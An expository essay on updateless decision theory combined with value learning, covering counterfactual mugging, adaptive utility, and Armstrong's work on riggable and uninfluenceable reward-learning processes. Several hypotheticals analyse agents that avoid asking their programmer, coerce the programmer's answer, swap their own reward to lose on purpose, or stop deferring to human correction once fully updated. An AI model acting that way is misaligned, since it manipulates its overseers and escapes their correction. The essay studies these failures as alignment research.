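# Updateless decision theory and learning one's own utility function

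## Choosing by policy, and learning what one values

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent compares all the plans it could adopt, picks the one that looked best before it observed anything, and keeps to that plan as observations come in. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, set out the first version on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and artificial intelligence, because existing theories ran into paradoxes. In value learning, a separate idea from the same circles, an agent starts out unsure which goals are right and gathers evidence about them. Each idea is fairly easy to state alone, but it is much less clear what an agent should do when it follows UDT and is also learning its own values.

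### Ordinary updating

The usual theory of choice describes an agent by its utility function and its prior. The utility function gives every possible world a number for how good the agent considers that world. The prior is the probability the agent assigns to each world before it makes any observation. An observation is any information the agent receives, such as a remark, a memory or the face of a coin. To find the expected utility of an option, the agent multiplies each world's utility by the probability of that world given the option, and adds up the results. For example, an agent that cares only about money, and values every dollar equally, accepts a bet that wins $30 with probability 1/3 and loses $6 otherwise, because the bet's expected utility is 10 − 4 = 6.

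When an observation arrives, most theories have the agent revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule: multiply the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then divide by the overall probability of the observation. An urn from Wei Dai's post will do as an example. It holds five red balls and five white ones, somebody draws them out one at a time without putting any back, and before each draw the agent has to state the probability of red. For the first two draws the prior is:

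- red then red: 2/9
- red then white: 5/18
- white then red: 5/18
- white then white: 2/9

When the first ball comes out red, the agent sets the probabilities of the two cases that begin with white to zero. The other two probabilities add up to 1/2, so the agent divides each by 1/2 to make them add up to one, and the probability that the second ball is red becomes 4/9. Updating consists of these two operations, striking out and rescaling. An updateful agent performs them after every observation and then takes the action that is best by the revised probabilities.

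### Choosing the whole policy

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. An updateless agent evaluates whole policies using its prior and picks the one with the highest expected utility. When it then observes something, it takes the action that the policy assigns to that observation.

Wei Dai reached this idea by asking the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, which he called S. The algorithm receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. He treated the physical universe as a program that calls S, so choosing Y determines how every program that calls S with input X will continue. The agent may not know which program its universe is, so it has a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over their histories taken together. This is more general than scoring each candidate separately,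 because it allows an agent's preferences about one world to depend on what happens in another. A "mathematical intuition" module supplies the probabilities of the histories given each output. Wei Dai acknowledged that how such a module should work was an open problem.

His 2009 version chose an output only for the input it received. In February 2010 he published a corrected version, UDT 1.1, after noticing that such an agent could fail to coordinate with itself. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with a coin flip. Somebody shows the agent how the coin landed and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. Under the 2009 rule, an agent that sees heads has to guess what it would have done on tails. If its prior leads it to expect that it would have taken $10, it takes $10 on heads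 too, and it reasons the same way on tails. An agent running UDT 1.1 instead compares the four possible policies. Taking $20 on both sides earns $20, taking $10 on both sides earns $10, and the two mixed policies earn nothing, so it takes $20 whichever side it sees.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the repaired version as a formula:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is one complete set of histories for all the candidate programs, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent carries out f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The sum runs over every E. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total without using any observations, and when it receives an input X, it returns f*(X). "UDT" below means this version.

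It may seem that an agent which never revises its probabilities must do badly at the urn. It does exactly as well as the updateful agent. Suppose it earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, and let p be the number its policy assigns to the observation "the first ball was red". Only the two cases that begin with red involve p, and their contribution to expected utility is

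2/9 × log p + 5/18 × log(1 − p).

This is largest at p = 4/9, the same value that Bayes' rule gave. Removing the white-first cases would only have dropped terms that do not contain p, and rescaling would have doubled both remaining terms, so neither step would have changed the best p. Wei Dai reached the same conclusion in his own set-up. If a program never calls the agent with the present input and does not depend on the agent's output, the agent can ignore it without setting its probability to zero and renormalising.

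The argument works because the payoff in each case depends only on what the agent does in that case. This is true of most everyday decisions, and Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, writes in *Updateless decision theories*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in 2016, that the two principles yield identical policies in normal problems. (He credits Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov jointly with inventing updateless decision theory.) The exceptions are problems in which the payoff in one case depends on what the agent would have done in another.

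### The counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) supplied the standard exception. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates it to 19 March 2009, about five months before Wei Dai's proposal. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent first learns of the game when Omega appears, says the coin came up tails and asks for the money. The game will not be repeated, and nothing else in the agent's life depends on the answer.

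An updateful agent refuses. It has seen tails, so it sets the heads case to zero, and in the case that remains paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. An updateless agent compares two policies by the prior:

| Policy | Heads (probability 1/2) | Tails (probability 1/2) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The updateless agent adopts the policy of paying, so it pays after seeing tails. It still gives the heads case full weight, although it knows the coin landed tails.

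The result holds even if the predictor is imperfect. Wei Dai rewrote the game as a short program, with the sides of the coin swapped, and required only that a decision to pay make the favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. The $100 and the $10,000 each have a weight of one half, so paying is the better policy if it raises the chance of the favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

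Nesov granted that paying looks absurd to someone who already knows the coin landed tails, since it does no good in the only world the agent will ever live in. But the same agent, asked at the right moment beforehand, would have wanted to commit to paying. According to LessWrong's entry, this conflict between earlier and later preferences is the main fault that UDT is meant to fix, and it occurs in both leading theories. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they bring about, favours a commitment to pay only until Omega scans the agent to make its prediction, since no later decision can affect the scan. Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of them would be, favours the commitment until the agent sees the coin. Once the agent has seen tails, both theories recommend refusing, except that, according to the entry, an agent that suspects it may itself be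 the simulation inside Omega's prediction can have reason to pay under either theory.

A symmetric version of the game makes refusal look worse. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterwards hands over $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. An updateful agent refuses whichever side it sees, because paying on that side doesn't affect the prize there. It ends with nothing either way, while an agent that pays ends with $9,900 either way, so paying doesn't require a net loss in the actual world for the sake of a world that never came about. This doesn't settle the original game, where an agent that pays on tails ends up $100 poorer, but it shows that discounting the other branch can leave an agent worse off for certain.

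Readers of Nesov's post also raised an objection that bears on how much the example proves. They imagined a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to precisely those agents who would have refused Omega. Let q be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − q that of meeting Omega. The policy of paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and the policy of refusing $10,000 × q, so paying is better only while q is below about 0.33. That seems right, and it does no harm to UDT as a rule for choosing. It does mean that the advice an updateless agent gets is only as good as its prior, and that meeting Omega in person does not improve the prior. (Whether a long run of muggings that all come up tails should change the agent's mind is a further problem.)

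One reader in the same discussion took the essence of UDT to be that an agent fixes its policy now and never updates it, and found this obviously wrong. This objection confuses a fixed policy with a fixed action. In the urn problem, the updateless agent begins by announcing 0.5. In Wei Dai's sample run, it announces 0.444 after one red ball, 0.375 after a second, and 0.429 after a white one. It responds to each draw because its policy assigns a different number to each history. The agent never drops the branches that observation has ruled out from its calculation, but in the urn problem this makes no observable difference.

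The difference can show up in more ordinary settings than Omega's. In an example from LessWrong's entry, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob steals a small amount. Carrying out the threat now would take effort and gain Alice nothing, so standard game theory counts the threat as irrational, even though Bob would have left her alone if he had known she would follow through. If Alice is updateless, she still gives weight to the branch in which her policy kept Bob from stealing. She follows through, provided that by her prior few people would steal from someone like her and she would rarely have to carry out the threat.

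### Learning values

All of these examples assume a fixed utility function that the agent knows. The agent at the urn may be unsure of the next colour, but it knows that it wants a high score, and Omega's victim knows that it wants money. Value learning removes this assumption. LessWrong's *Value Learning* describes a learner that considers many possible sets of values, weighted by how likely each is, and traces the suggestion to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value". *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) starts from the practical difficulty of writing values directly into an artificial agent, where mistakes could do lasting damage, and compares learning values to the way children pick them up as they grow.

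Suppose a machine looks after a garden, and its only aim is to satisfy its owner's real preferences. It gives probability 0.6 to the owner wanting the garden wild and 0.4 to the owner wanting it tidy. Each possibility is a value hypothesis, a candidate for the agent's true utility function together with a prior probability. If the owner then complains about the long grass, the machine should presumably lean towards tidiness.

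But the complaint bears on the machine's values only through some rule that connects complaints with preferences. That rule is the value-learning procedure, V, which turns observations into a verdict, or into probabilities, about which utility function is the right one. Somebody has to supply V, and a designer who thinks that people mean what they say would write a different procedure from one who thinks that they complain to have company. Their machines would then draw different conclusions from the same complaint. A value learner is still trying to find out what its scoring rule is, whereas the agent at the urn judged its forecasts by a rule that was the same whichever balls were drawn.

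A value learner usually has to act before it has finished learning, so it already has some values while it acquires others. Those values may give it a reason to steer what it learns. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection and describes an "indifferent" agent designed to avoid it.

Early UDT left no place for any of this. In Wei Dai's proposal the designer codes the utility function into S at the start, along with the list of programs the agent cares about. Translating a person's preferences faithfully into that form was, he wrote, a second major open problem, but it was a problem for whoever builds the agent, to be dealt with before the agent receives its first input. McAllister likewise lists the utility function among the things one must specify in order to have a UDT algorithm at all. The question of what an updateless agent should do on learning its own values did not come up,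 because such an agent had nothing of the kind to learn. (Nesov later defended an unchanging preference as part of the point of being updateless.)

The two ideas seem to conflict. Suppose the garden's owner makes it completely clear, by V's standard, that the garden should be tidy. A machine that learns this should seemingly stop working for a wild garden. But an updateless agent keeps giving branches their prior weight even after observation rules them out, and the branch in which the owner wants a wild garden has a prior weight of 0.6. The machine seems updateful if it drops that hypothesis, but if it keeps it, it may be unclear what the machine has learned.

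One might suspect that an updateless value learner must collapse into a plain expected-utility maximiser with fixed values. "Collapse" can mean at least three things. It can mean reducing the agent's uncertainty about values to a single fixed utility function, which one can do by defining that function over enlarged worlds that each include which value hypothesis is true. It can mean that the updateless policy prescribes the same acts as an agent would choose by Bayesian updating about its values. Or it can mean that the agent pursues one fixed compromise between the candidate values whatever it learns.

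## How uncertainty about values becomes a single utility function

The reduction to one utility function predates UDT by more than thirty years. In the mid-1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed adaptive utility, a theory of choice for people who are still finding out what they like. Cyert and DeGroot (1987) pointed out in *Adaptive Utility* that the usual theory allows for new information to change a person's probabilities but not their utilities.

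Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, a doctoral thesis at Durham University, gave the theory its foundations. His standard example is a woman choosing fruit for lunch. She has eaten many apples but never a banana, and although she can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, she can't taste it before she buys it. Houlding represents her true preferences by an unknown quantity θ, which he calls her state of mind. If u(r | θ) is the utility of a reward r when θ is the true state of mind, the adaptive utility of r is the average

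au(r) = Σ P(θ) × u(r | θ),

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. Houlding proved that if she accepts the ordinary axioms of expected-utility theory, then for any given probabilities over θ this average is her utility function in the ordinary sense. It ranks her options as she does, it values a gamble at the weighted average of its parts, and no other function does both, apart from changes of zero point and unit. The proof treats the possible utility values as if they were themselves prizes, and applies the axioms to them a second time.

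For a single choice, the theory therefore adds nothing, because the buyer acts as if her expected preferences were her real ones. It makes a difference when she chooses repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that an apple is worth 5 to her and a banana is worth either 8 or 0, with equal probability. For one lunch she should buy the apple, because the banana is worth only 4 on average. For two lunches she should start with the banana. She expects 4 from the first lunch, and from the second either 8 (if she liked the banana) or 5 (if she didn't and switches to an apple), for an expected total of 10.5, while two apples give 10. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes this sort of exploration as an investment that yields information.

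There is some evidence that real shoppers do this. Houlding reports that Erdem and Keane fitted such a model to three years of laundry-detergent purchases by American households. A version in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them matched the data slightly better than one in which they always buy whatever currently looks best. He is less persuaded by Cyert and DeGroot's claim that adaptive utility accounts for the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between lotteries that no fixed utility function can explain. He objects that it could do so only if people learned about their preferences just from being offered the lotteries.

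Two of Houlding's assumptions matter for what follows. The first is that the buyer cannot affect θ, so she can find out whether she likes bananas but cannot decide to like them. The second is that the candidate utility functions can be put on a common scale. Multiplying all of a utility function's values by three leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but it can change which option has the highest average across several functions. Suppose option 1 is worth 2 and option 2 is worth 4 in one state of mind, and they are worth 1 and 0 in another. If the two states are equally likely, option 2 has the higher average, 2 to 1.5. If we multiply the second pair of values by three, option 1 has the higher average, 2.5 to 2. The agent therefore needs a common scale as well as probabilities over θ to decide what to do. Houlding proposes setting the scale through hypothetical gambles over pairs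 of a reward and a state of mind, and he admits that this asks people to rank gambles that nobody could ever play.

### One function over histories

Dewey's "Learning What to Value" applied much the same construction to artificial agents. His agent revises its probabilities over utility functions according to its history, the complete record of its observations and actions. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong post, the agent chooses by considering every future history that could follow from each action. It weights each history by its probability given the action, and weights each utility function by the probability it would have if that history occurred.

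Let P(U | h) be the probability that the value-learning procedure V assigns to utility function U after the complete history h. Dewey's agent credits h with

W(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h),

where the sum runs over the candidate utility functions. Once the designer has specified V and the candidates, the right-hand side contains nothing that varies except h. W is therefore one fixed function of histories, and the expected utility of a policy f is

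EU(f) = Σ P(h | f) × W(h),

summed over histories. This has the same form as the formula that McAllister gave for UDT, with histories in place of his worlds and W in place of his utility function. An updateless agent can use it without any alteration to the theory.

Suppose each of the gardening machine's value hypotheses gives 1 to the kind of garden it favours and 0 to the other, and that V puts the probability of "tidy" at 0.9 after the owner complains about the long grass. W is then 0.9 for a history in which the owner complains and the machine mows, and 0.1 for a history in which the owner complains and the machine leaves the grass alone. The machine does not revise either number when the complaint arrives, because W had those values before anyone switched the machine on.

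In *Geometric UDT*, Abram Demski uses enlarged worlds instead. Each one includes the fact of what people value, and his single utility function scores the world by that standard. If V's probabilities are the probabilities of that fact given the history h, then W(h) is the expected value of Demski's function for an agent that knows only h.

In this sense, an updateless value learner does reduce to an expected-utility maximiser with fixed values. But this result is not very informative. Armstrong remarks in his 2015 paper that one can formally model any decision-making agent as maximising some utility function, possibly a very complicated one. An agent with a fixed utility function over histories can also still learn. The fruit buyer can write down at the start that "banana, liked it, banana" is worth 16, "banana, disliked it, apple" is worth 5 and "apple, apple" is worth 10. She never changes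 these figures, but what she eats on the second day still depends on what she found out on the first.

### When the best policy is the Bayesian one

Whether an updateless agent does what an ordinary Bayesian would do is a separate matter, and here one can prove something more useful. Let value hypothesis i have prior probability p_i. Let P(o | i) be the probability of observing o if i is true, and u_i(a) the utility of act a if i is true. A policy f assigns the act f(o) to the observation o, so its expected utility is

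EU(f) = Σ_i p_i Σ_o P(o | i) × u_i(f(o)).

Changing the order of the sums gives

EU(f) = Σ_o [ Σ_i p_i × P(o | i) × u_i(f(o)) ].

For each observation there is one bracket, and the only part of the policy inside it is the act assigned to that observation. The agent can therefore maximise the brackets separately. For each o, the best policy picks the act a with the largest value of

Σ_i p_i × P(o | i) × u_i(a).

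A Bayesian who has seen o uses Bayes' rule to give hypothesis i the probability p_i × P(o | i) / P(o), and then picks the act with the highest expected utility. Her expected utility for each act is the total above divided by P(o). P(o) is positive and the same for every act, so dividing by it doesn't change which act is best. The updateless agent and the Bayesian therefore choose the same act, except that they may break ties differently.

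This is the argument that worked for the urn, with the uncertainty moved from the next colour to the agent's own goals. Its conditions are easy to miss because they sit in the notation:

- The utility u_i(a) depends on the act and not on the rest of the policy. A predictor that pays the agent for what it would have done on another observation, as in the counterfactual mugging, breaks this condition.
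- Each hypothesis values only what happens in the worlds where it is true. (A hypothesis that also cares about worlds where another one is true, a nosy neighbour, violates this.)
- Neither P(o | i) nor p_i depends on f, so the agent's policy does not affect the signal, nor which hypothesis is true.

The condition on the signal is stricter than necessary. The fruit buyer influences what she observes, since she learns about bananas only by eating one. The agreement still holds, because she can work backwards from the last choice to the first, using Bayes' rule at each step. For this to work, the acts she actually takes must determine the probability of each observation in each state of mind, and none of them may change the state of mind itself.

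Demski's example of puppies and rainbows satisfies all the conditions. People value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and a very capable machine will fill the universe with one or the other. If people value rainbows, a universe of rainbows is worth 100 and a universe of puppies is worth 0. If they value puppies, a universe of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and a universe of rainbows is worth 0. The machine can tell which one people value within three seconds of being switched on. Demski compares the four possible policies, and the middle column below shows their scores. The right-hand column, which is not in his example, shows their scores when the machine gets only a signal that is right 80% of the time.

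| Policy | Signal always right | Signal right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 50 |
| Make the opposite of what the signal indicates | 0 | 19 |
| Make what the signal indicates | 95 | 76 |

The 76 is half of 0.8 × 90 plus half of 0.8 × 100. A Bayesian who updates on each signal reaches the same policy. After a puppy signal, she expects 0.8 × 90 = 72 from making puppies and 0.2 × 100 = 20 from making rainbows. After a rainbow signal, she expects 80 from rainbows and 18 from puppies. Following the signal is the best policy as long as its accuracy is above about 53%. Between about 47% and 53%, the machine should make rainbows regardless of the signal, and so would the Bayesian, because the signal is too weak to outweigh the extra 10 points that rainbows are worth.

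So in problems of this kind, an updateless agent responds to evidence about its values, just as the agent at the urn responded to the draws.

The example also shows that Houlding's worry about units matters more when the evidence is less conclusive, because the machine's choice then depends more on a comparison between puppies and rainbows that the evidence does not justify. Suppose somebody measures the value of puppies in different units, so that 90 becomes 450. With a perfect signal the machine behaves as before, since it never has to weigh puppies against rainbows. With the 80% signal it now always makes puppies, because even after a rainbow signal it expects 0.2 × 450 = 90 from puppies and only 80 from rainbows.

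Suppose that, before looking at the signal, the machine can make it indicate rainbows regardless of what people value. The signal then has the same probability under both hypotheses and provides no information, so the best the machine can do is make rainbows, for a score of 50. Leaving the signal alone scores 76. The machine therefore has a reason to protect its source of information, but only because the calculation assumes that tampering doesn't change what people value, which the definition of V doesn't guarantee.

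### Cake or death

Armstrong discussed the possibility of tampering in a 2012 LessWrong post, *Cake, or death!* In his example, an agent assigns equal probability to two utility functions. One gives 1 for every cake the agent bakes, and the other gives 1 for every death it causes. The agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which function is right. Asking loses no utility, and the answer will remove the agent's uncertainty.

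A badly built agent refuses to ask because it judges later acts by its present values. Those values are split evenly between cake and death, so the three deaths it will cause if it stays ignorant are worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake, worth 0.5 by its present values, or causing three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. An agent that follows Dewey's formula instead scores each history by the probabilities V assigns in that history, so it values the cake at 1 if the answer is "cake" and the three deaths at 3 if the answer is "death". Asking is then worth 2 on average and not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent asks.

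But suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake a cake worth 1. If it doesn't ask, V still weights the two utility functions equally and three deaths are worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. V in this version changes only when the programmer answers, even if the agent already knows what the answer would be. The agent can therefore keep its more convenient values by avoiding the programmer. If cakes had been the easy option, it would have been eager to ask, and willing to give up some utility to do so.

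Armstrong's remedy borrows from probability theory. Suppose a Bayesian is about to learn whether o is true. Her expected later probability for a hypothesis H is

P(H | o) × P(o) + P(H | not o) × P(not o) = P(H),

which is her present probability. She may well expect to change her mind, but she cannot expect to change it in a particular direction. This principle goes by the name of conservation of expected evidence. Armstrong asks for the same thing from a value learner and calls it conservation of expected ethics: for every candidate utility function and every action, the expected later probability that the function is correct must equal its present probability. An agent that obeys this can still ask a question that will move it from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. If it already knows that the answer will be "cake", however, it must be certain of cake now, and by not asking it gains nothing.

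One reader of the 2012 post suggested that the problem came from how Armstrong had described the worlds. His set-up has a single world in which the agent doesn't ask, and it doesn't specify what the programmer would have said. If each world instead specifies what would happen under each of the agent's strategies, knowing that the programmer would say "cake" rules out the worlds where death is right, whether or not the agent asks. That seems correct, and it amounts to adding a fact that determines the programmer's answer.

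Even conservation of expected ethics turned out to be too weak. In the 2015 paper, Armstrong supposes that the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is easy before it has to choose. If its values are evenly split, it will make three of the easy thing, for an expected value of 1.5. Suppose a reliable source is about to say that the right option is the hard one. After hearing this, the agent would make one of the hard thing, worth 1, so it would rather not hear it. But because the agent doesn't yet know which option is hard, the probabilities of cake and death being right both stay at 0.5, and the agent has obeyed the rule. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule to hold conditionally on any fact. For instance, given that death is the easy option, the expected later probability that death is right must equal its present probability on the same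 assumption.

He had presented a version of this problem a year earlier, in *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death* (2014), and a commenter there denied that any such agent would avoid the news. The commenter gave the example of an action whose utility is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1. If a trusted person reveals that it is 0.1, the agent's expectations fall, but it has no reason to wish it had stayed ignorant, since the action was worth 0.1 all along. A reply in the same thread compared the agent to a child who knows that his mother would forbid him a cookie if he asked. He doesn't consider it wrong to take one until she has forbidden it, so he takes the cookie without asking.

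I think the two sides were describing different agents. If what is right is a fact about the world, the commenter's proof applies, and avoiding the news is pointless. The proof doesn't apply if the mother makes the cookie wrong by saying so, because there is then no fact to learn before she speaks.

Suppose cake is worth 1 if cake is right, death is worth 3 if death is right, and each is equally likely to be right. The agent can also force its programmer to answer "death". Under one version of V, whatever answer the agent receives counts as the truth about its values. Under the other, the truth is independent of the answer, so an honest answer reveals it but a forced one leaves the agent as uncertain as before.

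| Policy | The answer counts as the truth | There is an independent fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ask honestly and follow the answer | 2 | 2 |
| Force the answer "death" and cause death | 3 | 1.5 |
| Don't ask, and cause death | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each column comes from a fixed function W over histories. The two functions agree on every history with an honest answer, but when the answer is forced, one assigns causing death a value of 3 and the other assigns it 1.5. This difference determines whether the agent coerces its programmer. Being updateless doesn't affect the outcome, because an updateful agent with the same W faces the same choice before it has observed anything and makes the same decision. A designer therefore needs to know which fixed function V has produced, since V must produce one.

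### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turned these examples into general definitions. Its reward functions assign a number to every complete history, so they are utility functions in the sense used so far. Its learning process, written ρ, corresponds to V and assigns a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R after each complete history h. The agent also has a prior ξ over a set of possible environments. An environment μ determines the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the agent's next action.

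A learning process is *uninfluenceable*, given ξ, if there is some rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment and satisfies, for every R and every complete history h,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ),

where the sum runs over environments. The environment alone then determines how likely each reward function is to be correct. The agent learns about its values by learning which environment it is in, as in ordinary Bayesian updating.

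To define the weaker property, Armstrong and colleagues write e(h) for the average of the reward functions, weighted by the probabilities that ρ gives them after h. This average is itself a reward function. A process is *unriggable*, given ξ, if for every partial history g the sum

Σ P(h | g, π, ξ) × e(h)

over complete histories h is the same for every policy π. The agent's plans then make no difference to the reward function it expects, on average, to end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

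Their running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor depending on what a parent advises. The child asks only one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking pays a reward of 10 if the banker's reward function turns out to be the right one, and medicine only 1 if the doctor's does. What kind of process this is depends on the prior:

- If the parents certainly agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals which world the child lives in.
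- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.
- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, since each parent is as likely to say one thing as the other. But it is not uninfluenceable. Take the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Because the mother's word is final, the rule η would have to make banking certainly right there, and because the father's is too, it would have to make medicine certainly right.

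Their chess example shows most clearly that an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it will be rewarded when its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps, the chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half, which makes the process unriggable. The agent swaps because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

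Any unriggable process can be rebuilt as an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any process ρ that is unriggable for ξ, there exist a second process, a set of environments and a prior over them such that the second process is uninfluenceable, the new prior gives the same chances for every next observation, and the average reward function after every complete history is unchanged. The new set can always be the set of all deterministic environments. The best behaviour stays the same because the averages do. The new process may, however, learn reward functions that nobody had proposed. In the third version of the careers example, if both parents would say "banker", the rebuilt process assigns one and a half times the banker's function minus half the doctor's. The theorem therefore shows that the chess player's behaviour can be redescribed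 as honest learning about a strange set of facts, but this does not make the behaviour any more acceptable.

Riggable processes carry a further risk. Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another, at a given history, if every outcome possible under the other policy is better than every outcome possible under it, according to every reward function that the process could ever favour. Two results connect this with rigging:

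- If the process is unriggable, a policy that maximises its value never sacrifices reward with certainty to any other policy.
- A process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling of its reward functions (one that preserves weighted averages) makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

Suppose the mother says "banker", the father says "doctor", and asking the mother loses 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks the mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet both utility functions rank asking the mother below asking the father. Asking the mother scores 9 instead of 10 by the banker's function, and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's.

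As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the learning procedure in terms of something the agent cannot affect. If the agent is told to maximise whatever reward function somebody will have written in an envelope an hour from now, it can write one there itself. If it is told to maximise the function that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, it can still write in the envelope but learns nothing by doing so. The general method is to pick a default policy, work out which reward functions the original process would have arrived at in each environment if the agent had followed that policy, and use those as the rule η. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

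They compared agents with and without this change in a small grid world. A robot collects money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each step subtracts 0.1 from its score. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the correct career. The table gives the scores of the best policies, which the agents learned by trial and error.

| What the robot believes the parents will say | Unmodified agent, by its own reckoning | Unmodified agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
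|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the unmodified robot walks to its mother to hear an answer it already knows, because its procedure responds only to the act of asking. In the second, it deliberately asks nobody, remains formally undecided and goes for the money. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer. These results follow from the problem's setup, so they illustrate the theorems more than they test them. The second row reproduces the behavior of the agent in the cake example, which avoids its programmer.

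The counterfactual method has its price. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, and that an uninfluenceable one requires its designers to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. A designer who wants to be able to correct V later is therefore giving up some of the protection. (Whether any V captures all of what people mean by their values is a further dispute.)

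They define a single reward function that gives each history the average of its candidate rewards, weighted by ρ. This function is W, and maximising it is the same as maximising the value of the learning process. But the reduction to one function loses information. They note that one cannot tell from W whether the process behind it is riggable. For example, W might give 3 to a history in which the agent extracts the answer "death" by force and then causes death. A corrupted learning process could have produced that W, and so could a designer who wanted exactly that from the start.

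### When there is nothing left to learn

Under Armstrong's formula, an agent with an uninfluenceable learning procedure can remain unsure which utility function is correct even after it has collected all the morally relevant information. Suppose the machine in Demski's example has gathered all the evidence that V recognises and still assigns a probability of 0.6 to puppies and 0.4 to rainbows. A universe of puppies is then worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 and a universe of rainbows 40, so it makes puppies. If people now object, the machine does not change course, because it has already taken into account anything it could have learned from their objections. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. He raised it against the hope that a machine which is unsure of its values will let people correct it or switch it off. Such a machine has a reason to defer only while deferring is informative,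 and afterwards it maximises whatever mixture remains. The same is true of an updateful agent. Either machine now looks like one that pursues a fixed compromise whatever it learns, although its earlier evidence determined the weights in that compromise.

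## Values that care about worlds where other values hold

An updateless agent learns its values just as a Bayesian does if, among other things, each value hypothesis scores only what happens in the worlds where it is true. Demski (2018) raised the case of a hypothesis that also scores what happens in other worlds, in the comments under his LessWrong post *Complete Class*. The problem had come up in a discussion with Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor. *Geometric UDT* credits Appel with discovering and naming it.

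Demski's example was an agent that doesn't know whether vegetarianism or carnivorism is right, but can find out because the two make different predictions about the world. In the simple case, the vegetarian hypothesis counts only the meat that people eat in "veg-world", where vegetarianism is right, and the carnivorous hypothesis counts only the meat they eat in "carn-world". An agent that discovers it is in carn-world can serve steak, because the steak makes no difference to the vegetarian score. But a vegetarian hypothesis may also count the meat eaten in carn-world, which makes it a nosy neighbour. An updateless agent in carn-world still gives the vegetarian hypothesis its prior weight, so if that hypothesis is nosy, serving steak lowers the value of the whole policy.

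### How one world can matter in another

Such a hypothesis may not be possible. *Geometric UDT* represents a world as a list of propositions, each marked true or false, and a utility function assigns each list a score. A function that values puppies might count the locations that have a puppy. Demski's combined function first checks what people value, so it counts puppies only in puppy-world, and puppy-world's list seems to cover only the puppies in that world.

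Demski answers that a world can contain facts about other worlds. Somebody in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, or carefully work out what the machine would have done there. Even if nobody does, mathematics contains a description of both worlds, or at least a good approximation, and mathematical propositions are true or false in puppy-world too. Demski calls such propositions "windows to other worlds". A utility function that depends on them can score what happens in rainbow-world using only puppy-world's list. For example, people who care about puppy-like patterns in the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules) have nosy values if they care about the patterns in the abstract, and not just about those on somebody's screen. This doesn't require believing that other possible worlds exist.

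These propositions matter for a decision only if the agent's policy affects them. Most of mathematics stays the same whatever the machine does. But an accurate model of rainbow-world includes the machine, and the modelled machine's behaviour depends on the policy, as in Wei Dai's original proposal.

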